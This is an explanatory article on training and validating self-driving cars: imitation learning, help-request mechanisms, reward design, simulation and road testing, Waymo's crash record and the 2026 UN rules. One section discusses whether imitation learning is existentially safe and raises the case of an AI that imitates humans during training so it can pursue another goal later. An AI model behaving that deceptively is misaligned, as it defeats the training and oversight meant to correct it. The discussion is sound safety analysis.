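| Software version, supervisor code and time into the shift | They help separate changes in the robot from changes in the person |

The team also needs records of crashes, near misses and kilometers driven without a takeover. Otherwise, it can't calculate rates or find cases where someone should have intervened.

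### Letting the robot ask for help

A robot that can detect when it needs help could spare its supervisor some of this watching. Usually, the robot hands over control when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, but *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows how this can fail. In one simulated drive, the car in front suddenly turned right. An expert would have taken over, but the robot didn't request help because its networks agreed with one another, which kept the measured uncertainty low. On a curve that the policy could handle, the uncertainty was high enough to trigger a request.

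Their alternative, AIM, predicts whether an expert would intervene.

1. An expert supervises the first two drives and takes over when necessary.
2. A network learns to give the expert's actions a score of −1, and the robot's actions +1 where they differ clearly from the expert's.
3. Further training carries high scores back to earlier moments, so that the robot can ask before the danger arrives.
4. The robot asks for help when its score is among the highest 5 percent in its own recent driving, and takes control back when its actions are close enough to the expert's.

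The table compares methods that each used 2,000 steps of the expert's attention and were tested in scenes not used in training.

| Method | What starts a takeover | Successful drives |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Nothing | 33% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | High doubt | 58% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | High doubt | 60% |
| HG-DAgger | The expert's decision | 61% |
| PVP, which also learns a score from takeovers | The expert's decision | 62% |
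| AIM | A prediction that the expert would intervene | 82% |
| The expert | | 84% |

AIM's lead depends partly on how the researchers measured the expert's attention. Every practice step with HG-DAgger counted against the budget because the expert was watching, but only the steps under expert control counted with AIM, so the robot could practice for 7,700 steps instead of 2,000. On a public road, somebody would have to watch those extra steps too. The expert was also a trained network, which responds instantly, whereas a person who has been reading needs time to look up and understand the traffic.

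Requests for help are most useful in simulation, or in robots that can stop safely and wait. On the road, they can supplement a supervisor who is already watching, because the robot may notice some errors that the supervisor misses. The supervisor can also catch errors that the robot makes confidently.

### A guarantee for an imitator that asks

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves that a robot can ask for help less and less often while remaining unlikely to cause events that its demonstrator would almost never cause. Unlike earlier proofs, this one does not assume that training can restart after each attempt, for example with a new car after a crash.

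The imitator keeps a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a probability based on the actions seen so far. It considers a model only if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. It assigns each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives.

Suppose the imitator is choosing what to do at a yellow light and two models remain under consideration. One gives braking a probability of 90 percent and continuing 10 percent, while the other gives 60 and 40. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it brakes 60 percent of the time and continues 10 percent of the time. In the remaining 30 percent of cases, it asks the demonstrator to choose. As the models' predictions converge, the lower probabilities add up to nearly 100 percent and the requests become rare.

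Let w be the probability that the imitator gives the true model at the start, and A the number of possible actions. The true model stays among those taken seriously with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. The amount of asking also has a limit, where qₜ is the probability of asking at step t:

expected value of Σ qₜ³ ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³

If w is 0.1, α is 0.001 and there are two actions, the true model has at least a 99 percent chance of staying on the list. But the limit on requests for help is about 5 × 10¹¹. At ten decisions a second, a robot could ask for help with every decision for 1,600 years before reaching it. The bound on dangerous events is also very loose. With the same numbers, it limits the risk of even a single decision only if the demonstrator's own chance of causing the event is below about 10⁻³⁴⁵⁰.

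The method can do far better in practice. Cohen and colleagues simulated an assistant that learned to choose restaurants for three demanding clients from about half a million possible models. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which required a choice, it asked for help an average of about 487 times. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that are hard to meet on a road. The list must contain an exact model of the demonstrator, and the designers must set α well below w without knowing w. Other people must react to an action the same way whether the robot or the demonstrator chose it, but a pedestrian may wait for eye contact, which is impossible if no one is in the driver's seat. The demonstrator must also answer before the next action. At 50 km/h, a car travels 28 meters during a two-second wait, and the proof doesn't cover what the car does in that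 time.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

People who operate robots remotely tend to move slowly and sometimes make mistakes. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL-100*, therefore used demonstrations as the starting point for trial and error with real robot arms. The eight tasks included pouring, folding towels and boxes, and loading a juicer.

1. People demonstrated each task by teleoperation, and a diffusion policy learned to imitate them.
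2. The robot practiced with this policy. The researchers trained it on the recorded runs, accepted changes that an automatic evaluation judged to be improvements, and repeated the process.
3. In a shorter final stage, the robot learned from its newest attempts as it practiced, to remove the rare failures that remained.

On seven tasks, a person pressed a key to award one point for success. Small penalties discouraged slow and jerky movements. Training also limited how much each update could change the policy. With a limit of 20 percent, for example, raising an action's probability from 10 percent brings no further gain past 12 percent.

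| Stage | Average success | Recording or practice time, all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Best imitation policy | 67.8% | 12.5 hours |
| After training on recorded practice | 91.8% | 45.3 more hours |
| After the final stage | 100% | 39.5 more hours |

The finished policies succeeded in all 1,000 test runs, 450 with the standard version and 550 with a faster one. In a block-pushing task, the robot completed 20 runs in the time an expert operator needed for 17. It also made juice in a shopping mall for about seven hours without failing.

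The results are impressive, but most tasks had only 50 trials per version. After 50 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be almost 6 percent, and after the 250 in a row for towel folding, it could still be about 1.2 percent. Changed conditions also caused failures. Success averaged 90 percent with new materials, surfaces and shapes, and a pouring policy succeeded only 60 percent of the time with a different container, even after further training.

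A car can't practice the way the arms did, because they made about 7,000 practice attempts and the best imitation policy had failed a third of the time in tests. *'Robot kindergarten' opens in Beijing, exploring self-learning beyond human-led training* (Zhang, 2026) describes a center where a robot that walks into a wall learns from the collision, but a collision on a road could kill someone. Driving developers therefore need simulators, or models that predict the results of an action. In *RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), robot arms practiced in a learned model of this kind, and success on three real tasks rose by at least 35 percentage points compared with earlier methods. Such practice depends on the model's accuracy, since a policy may learn to exploit the model's errors.

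### How a flawed reward misleads a policy

Suppose designers give a robot car −0.1 points for each second of travel and −100 for a collision. At a left turn across traffic, the car can wait 30 seconds for a large gap and lose 3 points. It can also take a smaller gap now, with a 2 percent risk of collision, and lose 2 points on average. The policy with the higher reward takes the smaller gap, although the penalty for a collision looked severe. The penalty would have to exceed 150 points to make the car wait.

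A common safeguard is to keep the policy close to a trusted one, π₀, by subtracting a penalty for the difference between them:

objective = reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy then takes each action with probability proportional to π₀ × exp(reward/λ).

In the example, taking the smaller gap gains 1 point. If λ is 0.1 and a careful driver would take this gap once in a million times, a policy held close to the driver would take it about 2 percent of the time. But engineers have only a learned imitation of the driver. At an unfamiliar intersection, the imitation may be uncertain and give the smaller gap a probability of 1 percent. With the same λ, the best policy would then take it 99.6 percent of the time.

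Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, analyze this weakness in theory. Keeping a robot close to a learned imitator rules out actions the person would clearly never take, but leaves room for actions where the imitator's prediction is uncertain. They propose a cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability found among several plausible models. If one of these models gives a one-in-a-million chance that the person would take the smaller gap, the imitator uses that figure, and the robot can ask a person instead of choosing. They acknowledge that the continuing need for human oversight may be a serious drawback.

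### Whether imitation is safer than optimization

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), the theorists Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter use three premises to make a broader case for staying close to human behavior. They are concerned with advanced AI in general and the worst possible outcome, human extinction.

1. No human has ever killed everyone.
2. A system that did so would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
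3. An advanced system trained to imitate humans will probably do it well.

A system that learns by imitating people would therefore probably not kill everyone. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* contrasts such systems with those that learn to pursue a reward over the long term. Training makes the latter as competent as possible rather than as humanlike as possible, so nothing limits them to the kinds of plans that people carry out.

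Several objections concern the third premise. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that an imitator may learn a slightly wrong version of how people plan. For example, a person may plan only a few steps ahead, while the imitator plans without that limit and becomes dangerous. Cohen and Hutter's second premise suggests the reply that such a planner would act differently from a person, so it would be a bad imitator and training would correct it. This reply is convincing only if the difference appears during training. A related objection, which Cohen and Hutter also reject, is that a system could imitate people during training in order to pursue another goal later. If the imitator keeps learning and asking for help, like the one in the 2021 proof, there would at least be more chances for the difference to appear.

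In *Against mimicry*, Christiano points out that if a system can't match a person exactly, the outcome depends on how it approximates that person. A humanoid robot whose arms turn the wheel too slowly to copy a driver's swerve might swerve only halfway and hit the obstacle, when braking would have been safe. This objection is hard to answer in general, but engineers can test whether it applies by looking for actions that the robot's body can't reproduce.

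Comments on *Just Imitate Humans?* raise the concern that people, and therefore their imitators, may not be safe in extreme circumstances. The first premise covers only what people have done so far, but an imitator with unusual speed or power could face choices no human has faced.

The argument also doesn't cover systems trained with reinforcement learning after imitation, such as NVIDIA's driving models. If the reward includes speed but not cyclists' comfort, further training can remove the generous passing distance that the policy learned from people. Limiting the size of each update slows this down but doesn't prevent it over many updates.

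For an ordinary robot car, the relevant risk is a crash rather than extinction, and the first premise has no useful equivalent because people do cause crashes. A perfect imitator of ordinary drivers would crash about as often as they do. Still, its mistakes are more likely to resemble human ones, which other road users know to expect. Reinforcement learning can reduce those mistakes, but the team then has to look for new ones that no driver in the recordings made.

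## Testing whether the robot drives safely

Even when a robot has practiced until its supervisor seldom takes over, its developers don't yet know how it would drive unsupervised. Teams usually test in five settings, starting with the cheapest and least dangerous.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop comparison | Gross errors, and predictions that got worse since the last version | Drift, recovery and the reactions of other road users |
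| Closed-loop simulation | Where the policy's own mistakes lead, even in situations too dangerous to stage | Anything the simulator omits or gets wrong |
| Closed track | The effect of real brakes, tires, sensors and delays | The variety of a real street |
| Supervised road driving | Situations nobody thought to test | What would have happened without the supervisor |
| Driving without a supervisor | The crash rate of the complete system | The rate of very rare events, until the fleet has driven enormous distances |

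### How well open-loop scores predict driving

Open-loop tests are quick and repeatable, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats their scores only as supporting evidence. These tests hide the effects of a policy's own mistakes and can penalize good driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a policy often loses points for a valid alternative to what the human did, such as passing an obstacle on the other side.

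In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for policies tested in both ways. For seven policies, they compared the average distance between the predicted and human paths with the driving score on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator. UniAD had the smallest path error, 0.73 meters, but the second-lowest driving score. Hydra-NeXt had the highest driving score, with a path error of 0.92 meters. If path error predicted driving well, the rank correlation between the two would be close to −1. Wang and colleagues report −0.36, but the seven pairs of figures they print give −0.14. With so few policies, neither value is distinguishable from chance.

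A newer open-loop score does better. NAVSIM takes the path that a policy plans for the next four seconds and checks it against a recording in which everyone else moves as they did in reality:

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC is zero if the path causes a collision, and DAC is zero if the path leaves the drivable area. Either one makes the whole score zero. TTC measures whether the car keeps enough time to avoid a collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. Across eight policies, the score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive score. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83, but the collision term had only 0.45, probably because all eight policies scored between 97.8 and 99.5 percent on it.

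SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight systems and came third in NAVSIM, but it came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to penalties for driving too slowly. This is doubtful, because the Bench2Drive rules they used for this comparison report slowness separately. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark built from real traffic scenes, the policy with the largest path error also drove worst, but the policy with the smallest error did not drive best. Open-loop scores therefore seem reliable enough to rule out a bad version, but not to choose between good ones.

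### Current results in closed-loop simulation

Bench2Drive has 220 short routes with 44 kinds of interactive situation. The driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. A car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle (0.6) and runs a red light (0.7) scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. The table shows the five highest scores that Wang and colleagues had found by May 2026, with UniAD, an older system, for comparison.

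| Policy | Driving score | Routes completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 | 89.2 | 70.0% |
| DiffRefiner | 87.1 | 71.4% |
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 69.1% |
| SimLingo | 86.0 | 67.3% |
| DriveSuprim | 83.0 | 60.0% |
| UniAD | 45.8 | 16.4% |

Even the best of these research systems failed on more than a quarter of the routes. The routes are full of difficult situations, so the failure rate on an ordinary trip would be lower. By contrast, Kieto's policy drove its collision-free hours in CARLA with no other traffic.

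### Choosing scenarios and hiding some of them

Teams take scenarios from police crash records, near misses in their own fleets, traffic rules and the conditions in the operational design domain, then vary the speeds, distances and lighting. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. Waymo's *Safety Impact* reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

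A pass rate means little unless the team also knows how often each scenario occurs. The expected number of crashes is:

crashes per million km = Σ (encounters per million km × chance of a crash in each)

Suppose another car cuts in once every 1,000 kilometers, and the policy crashes in one of 10,000 simulations of this scenario. A million kilometers would then include 1,000 cut-ins and an expected 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 crashes from them. If a child runs out once every 100,000 kilometers and the policy crashes in one of 100 simulations, the same distance would include 10 such events and an expected 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 crashes. The policy's crash rate in simulation is a hundred times higher in the second scenario, but both scenarios add the same number of expected crashes per kilometer.

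Some scenarios must stay hidden from the developers, because repeated testing on the same set inflates the results even if nobody cheats. Suppose a team has 20 versions of a policy, each of which would pass 90 percent of all scenarios. On a set of 100, the highest-scoring version will typically pass about 95 by luck alone. If the team also retrains on its failures, the policy may learn those particular cases rather than the skill. An independent tester can keep a separate set, tell the developers the type of failure but not the exact scene, and replace scenarios once the developers have learned too much about them. Bench2Drive lacks this protection because its routes are public.

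### Checking the simulator against reality

A simulator needs its own test before anyone relies on its results.

1. Engineers perform the same maneuver on a track and in simulation, then compare the car's path and stopping distance.
2. They rebuild a recorded scene in the simulator and give the policy both the real and the simulated images. Its actions should be nearly the same.
3. They compare simulated road users with real ones, including the gaps they accept and how quickly they react.
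4. They predict the results of new track and road tests, carry out those tests and count the wrong predictions. None of these tests may have served to tune the simulator.

The errors found this way determine how much margin the car needs to pass a simulated test. Suppose a simulated car brakes from 50 km/h at 8 m/s² and stops in 12.1 meters, one meter short of a pedestrian. If the real car brakes at only 7.2 m/s² on that surface, it hits the pedestrian at about 8 km/h. A check on a dry track would not reveal such an error on a wet one, so engineers have to repeat the check across the operating domain.

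Regulators have not settled how good a simulator must be. GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of United Nations meetings on vehicle rules describe a proposal to let virtual tests replace physical ones, and list credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among its open issues.

### On the track and on the road with a supervisor

On a closed track, engineers can measure how the whole system performs, from camera to brakes. They can time a soft pedestrian dummy's movement exactly and repeat the test after changing the light or wetting the surface, but a small number of passes is weak evidence that the car is safe. If the car stops for the dummy 30 times out of 30, its true failure rate could still be 9.5 percent, because a car with that failure rate would pass 30 tests in a row about one time in twenty (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). The dummy also doesn't react to the car as a pedestrian might, by hesitating,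 waving it on or changing direction.

Supervised driving exposes the robot to real people, but the supervisor prevents the collisions that the test is meant to count. Engineers therefore use the log of each takeover to simulate what the robot would have done if the supervisor had not intervened. They might estimate that two of five takeovers in 100,000 kilometers prevented a collision, but the accuracy of that estimate depends on the simulator. The number of takeovers depends on the route and the supervisor.

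Even long road tests may be too short to measure injury rates. Google's cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 and were in 11 crashes. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, cites an analysis that found this was too few miles to draw conclusions about injuries or deaths. Kalra and Paddock then calculated how many miles would be enough.

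### How far a car must drive without a death

The calculation gives how far a fleet must drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is below a human benchmark r.

1. If the rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − r.
2. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is tiny.
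3. For 95 percent confidence, a fleet no safer than the benchmark must have at most a 5 percent chance of such a run, so e^(−rn) = 0.05.
4. Solving for n gives:

n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3.00 / r

In 2013 the US traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, or 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

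The latest full-year figure hardly changes the result. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which gives 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which gives 303 million miles, though a single quarter is a less reliable guide than a year. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the National Safety Council, a nonprofit that makes its own estimates, puts the rate for that period at 1.12, which gives 267 million miles.

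These are minimum distances, and any deaths increase them. At the 2025 rate, one death raises the requirement to about 431 million miles, and two raise it to 572 million. To measure a death rate of 1.09 to within 20 percent, a fleet would need about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Showing a 20 percent improvement over human drivers would take about 5 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes such estimates for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This inaccuracy matters little at 5 billion miles, where about 44 deaths would be expected, and the failure-free formula doesn't use the normal distribution.

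The formula holds only if the risk per mile stays the same and one death doesn't make another more likely. The test miles must also resemble the miles the car will drive later. Driving 272 million miles on sunny suburban streets doesn't show how safely a fleet drives in snow. The human death rate must come from the same kind of driving as well, but the national figure combines freeways, country roads and city streets.

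A software update violates the first condition, because retraining a network can change its behavior in ways the engineers did not intend. Suppose a fleet drives 250 million miles with one version and 22 million with the next, all without a death. The combined miles meet the 2025 standard, but the new version's miles alone rule out only a rate above 13.6 deaths per 100 million miles, about 12 times the human rate. To count the earlier miles, the developers need evidence that the new version is at least as safe, such as results on the same hidden scenarios. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) cites an argument by Bishop and colleagues that developers inevitably build confidence step by step in this way, and that they should limit the risk at each step because their safety claims have a real chance of being wrong.

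### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the largest public record of driving without anyone at the wheel. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars were in, whoever was at fault, with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas.

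| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from the exact Poisson method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a count, and don't include any uncertainty in the human figures. The first interval is the widest because it is based on only three crashes.

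Waymo's cars had 7 reported-injury crashes with pedestrians, 93 percent fewer than the 93 expected, and 86 percent fewer with cyclists than expected. The smallest significant reduction was 48 percent, for front-to-rear crashes between vehicles. Waymo can do little about some of these, since a car waiting at a light can't avoid a driver who fails to stop behind it.

The human baseline comes from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which can change the baseline a great deal. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes how Waymo's cars moved into busier parts of San Francisco when the commercial service began. The expected human crash rate for their routes rose from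 below the county average to more than 30 percent above it.

Waymo also raises the human figure for reported injuries, because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the expected number would be about 700 and the reduction about 74 percent. Waymo does not correct the human figures for the other two outcomes, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are.

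### Criticisms of the record, and the replies

The most obvious objection is that Waymo employees did the comparison. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* acknowledges that outside evaluators should do more of this work, but points out that the data are available to them. Peer reviewers also examined the method, including for *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a study of 56.7 million miles by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues.

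Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, have since made their own comparison in *Rise of the machines*. They read descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, counting doubtful cases. Their rate of such crashes was 68 percent below that of human drivers (95 percent interval 60 to 75 percent). For nonfatal injury crashes, the reduction was 81 percent (68 to 89 percent). The study still relied on Waymo's own mileage figures, and the judgments about police reports were subjective.

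Both comparisons found that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they use very different baselines. In San Francisco, Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS use 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of only about 1.5 in this roughly fivefold gap. Much of the rest probably arises because Waymo weights its baseline toward busy districts, while Teoh and colleagues use an average for the urban area. They found 76 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, compared with 90 percent fewer in Waymo's figures, so the evidence that there is a benefit is stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

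Nobody yet knows how Waymo's fatality rate compares with that of human drivers. When the company was giving just over 50,000 paid rides a week, the safety researcher Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. Its mileage has since grown so fast that it has almost reached the distance it would have needed to drive without a death, but there has been at least one. An Arizona newspaper article, *Data*, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was hit by another vehicle. With one death, 271.3 million miles only rules out a rate above about 1.75 per 100 million miles. This comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage in one respect, because its count includes deaths whoever caused them, while the national rate counts each death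 only once, however many vehicles were in the crash. Waymo says that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) argues that proof across many environments will take billions of miles.

The absence of deaths in the IIHS study was also weak evidence. Human drivers in the same areas would be involved in an average of about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, so they would have had none about a third of the time.

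Empty cars reduce injuries because nobody inside can get hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes they studied had no occupants. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is on board, fell by a similar amount. The airbag figures make it unlikely that empty cars explain most of the reduction in injuries.

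Another complaint is that average human drivers are too easy to beat, because they include drunk and distracted people and many drive old cars. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo partly addresses the problem of old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than drivers of recent cars with modern assistance systems, and 92 percent fewer than all drivers. No comparable crash rate exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

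Waymo combines many software versions in one record. It says that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for useful statistics, that research on other safety systems also combines versions, and that it evaluates each release separately before using it. The record is also weighted toward newer software. It contained 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, and the first half of 2026 supplied 37 percent of the current total. Three months before the latest update, Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 94, 82 and 82 percent for the same three outcomes. This stability is reassuring, but the two totals share most of their miles, so a fault in the newest version could go unnoticed.

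A robot car can also have a good average safety record and still regularly drive dangerously in certain situations. Koopman expects people to judge robotaxis by individual incidents as well as statistics, especially when children are in danger. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, is examining a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. Waymo's crash comparison covers only surface streets, so it does not include freeways, where the company paused service in May 2026 to fix how its cars handle construction sites.

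### What the record says about imitation-trained systems

Waymo's results show that a system trained partly on human driving can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do, at least in certain cities. It is unclear whether imitation produced the improvement, because the cars also learn from their own driving, a separate system checks each proposed path, and remote staff can answer questions when a car is unsure. The record contains no comparison with the same cars using only an imitation-trained policy.

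It is also weak evidence about other companies' cars, even those at the same level of automation. General Motors' Cruise ended driverless operation in October 2023, the month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 driverless Cruise crashes that people might have reported to the police, but couldn't calculate a crash rate without mileage figures. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) concludes that the industry has no common standard for judging safety claims.

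Because mileage data is missing, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies that file reports. This can show that intersections account for a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of people's, but not how often either group crashes. Some researchers use one type of crash as a substitute for mileage, assuming that the technology doesn't affect that type. Scanlon and colleagues consider this unsuitable for automated driving, because a system that does all the driving can affect every type of crash. A company that wants to claim a lower crash rate for its imitation-trained car therefore has to publish its miles.

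## What the law requires before a machine drives alone

Whether a robot car may drive alone is a legal decision, and its crash record is only part of the evidence. The rules that governments adopted at the United Nations on June 24, 2026 require the manufacturer to explain, with evidence, why the car is safe enough, and they let officials check that explanation. They do not set a minimum number of crash-free miles.

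### Licensing, type approval and self-certification

A driver's license lets a person drive almost any ordinary car after an examiner has watched them drive for perhaps half an hour. Such a short test can work because the examiner already knows a lot about people, for instance that someone who stops for one pedestrian will also recognize a pedestrian in a different coat.

European Union countries use *type approval*. The manufacturer submits a vehicle design to a government authority, which examines it, arranges tests and then allows the manufacturer to sell identical copies. The United States uses *self-certification*, in which the manufacturer itself declares that its vehicles meet the safety standards. No official has to approve a vehicle before it goes on sale, but the regulator can investigate afterward and order a recall.

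Driving software is both a part of the vehicle and its driver, so regulators have had to extend vehicle law to cover driving behavior. Approving faulty software is also riskier than passing a bad driver in a driving test, because every car that runs the software has the same fault.

### The UN rules and their dates

The UN adopted two instruments because countries belong to different agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognize one another's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement, which also includes countries that let manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. The negotiators aimed for the same technical requirements in both instruments.

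Regulation No. 185 will enter into force on about January 30, 2027, unless too many governments object. The six-month period for objections began on July 30, 2026, when the United Nations notified governments. The regulation will not bind a country that objects or gives notice that it won't apply it yet. News reports disagree about when the rules take effect, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date roughly a month after the vote, which is wrong for Regulation No. 185.

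The GTR has no comparable date. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which reprints the official session report, the UN entered it in its registry on June 24 after a consensus vote of 12 parties, including China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The GTR has no direct effect on manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is then expected to begin incorporating all or part of it into national law, or to give written notice of why it can't.

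| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Open to objections | In force about January 30, 2027 |
| GTR No. 26 | Established June 24, 2026 | Each country decides |
| UN guidance on applying both | Draft | Possible adoption in March 2027 |
| EU Regulation 2026/481 | In force | Authorities apply it to automated parking |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, but not fully in effect | Government target of late 2027 |
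| China's GB 44721:2026 | Published July 30, 2026 | New types from July 1, 2027, all types a year later |

*Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) gives the date for the guidance. If both timetables hold, authorities will be able to grant approvals under Regulation No. 185 about two months before they have agreed guidance on how to judge applications.

### What the manufacturer must do

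In March, Japan's representative told the UN forum that the rules rely more on company procedures, the safety case and reporting than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). The most detailed public account of the duties is *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), in which the law firm Sidley describes the January draft of the GTR.

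First, the manufacturer needs a *safety management system*, a set of procedures and responsibilities covering development, production and use on the road. Internal and external auditors examine it periodically. Under draft guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, authorities should check, among other things, who is responsible for safety, whether those people are qualified, and how staff can share safety information. Auditors can discover that nobody had the authority to stop a release, but a well-run company can still train a bad driving policy, and they may miss it because they examine the company rather than the car.

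The manufacturer must also show that its tests are credible. It has to combine simulation with tests on tracks and real roads, and it must know where its simulator is inaccurate. The authority can demand demonstrations or further tests. The test results go into the safety case, which has to show that no unreasonable risk remains within the car's operational design domain.

Every car needs a data storage system that protects its records from tampering. Under recommendations summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, it would log when the driving system switches on or off, leaves its domain or responds to a failure, and would store sensor and motion data around a collision. A May 2026 proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have it store images from seven seconds before the event to seven seconds after. That is long enough to show a missed red light but may be too short to capture compounding error,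 which can begin earlier. Developers who want to learn from a crash should therefore keep a longer record.

Finally, the manufacturer must monitor its cars in use, investigate safety problems and report serious ones. One reportable event is a failure to reach a *mitigated risk condition*, such as a safe stop, when the car needs to. The engineering body SAE pointed out in April that the draft did not require a report when a car stopped in an unsafe place, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The manufacturer might therefore not have to report a car that stops just past a blind bend.

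Regulators also want warning signs that appear before crashes. The European Commission tested some on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes involving human drivers. GlobalAutoRegs reports that following distance separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous by this measure than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88 percent of the time. Because normal driving is so much more common, most alarms based on this measure alone would be false. The measure is more useful for spotting changes between two software versions.

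### The competent and careful driver

The system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's crash comparison. The draft global regulation also requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision," so a car that another driver hits from behind has not necessarily broken this rule.

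The rules don't define this driver in numbers, and the draft guidance lets manufacturers choose how to apply the standard as long as they explain their choice. They can build a *reference driver*, a model with a set reaction time and braking force, or describe the behavior expected in each situation. The guidance doesn't presume any method is better, but the choice can affect whether a vehicle meets the standard.

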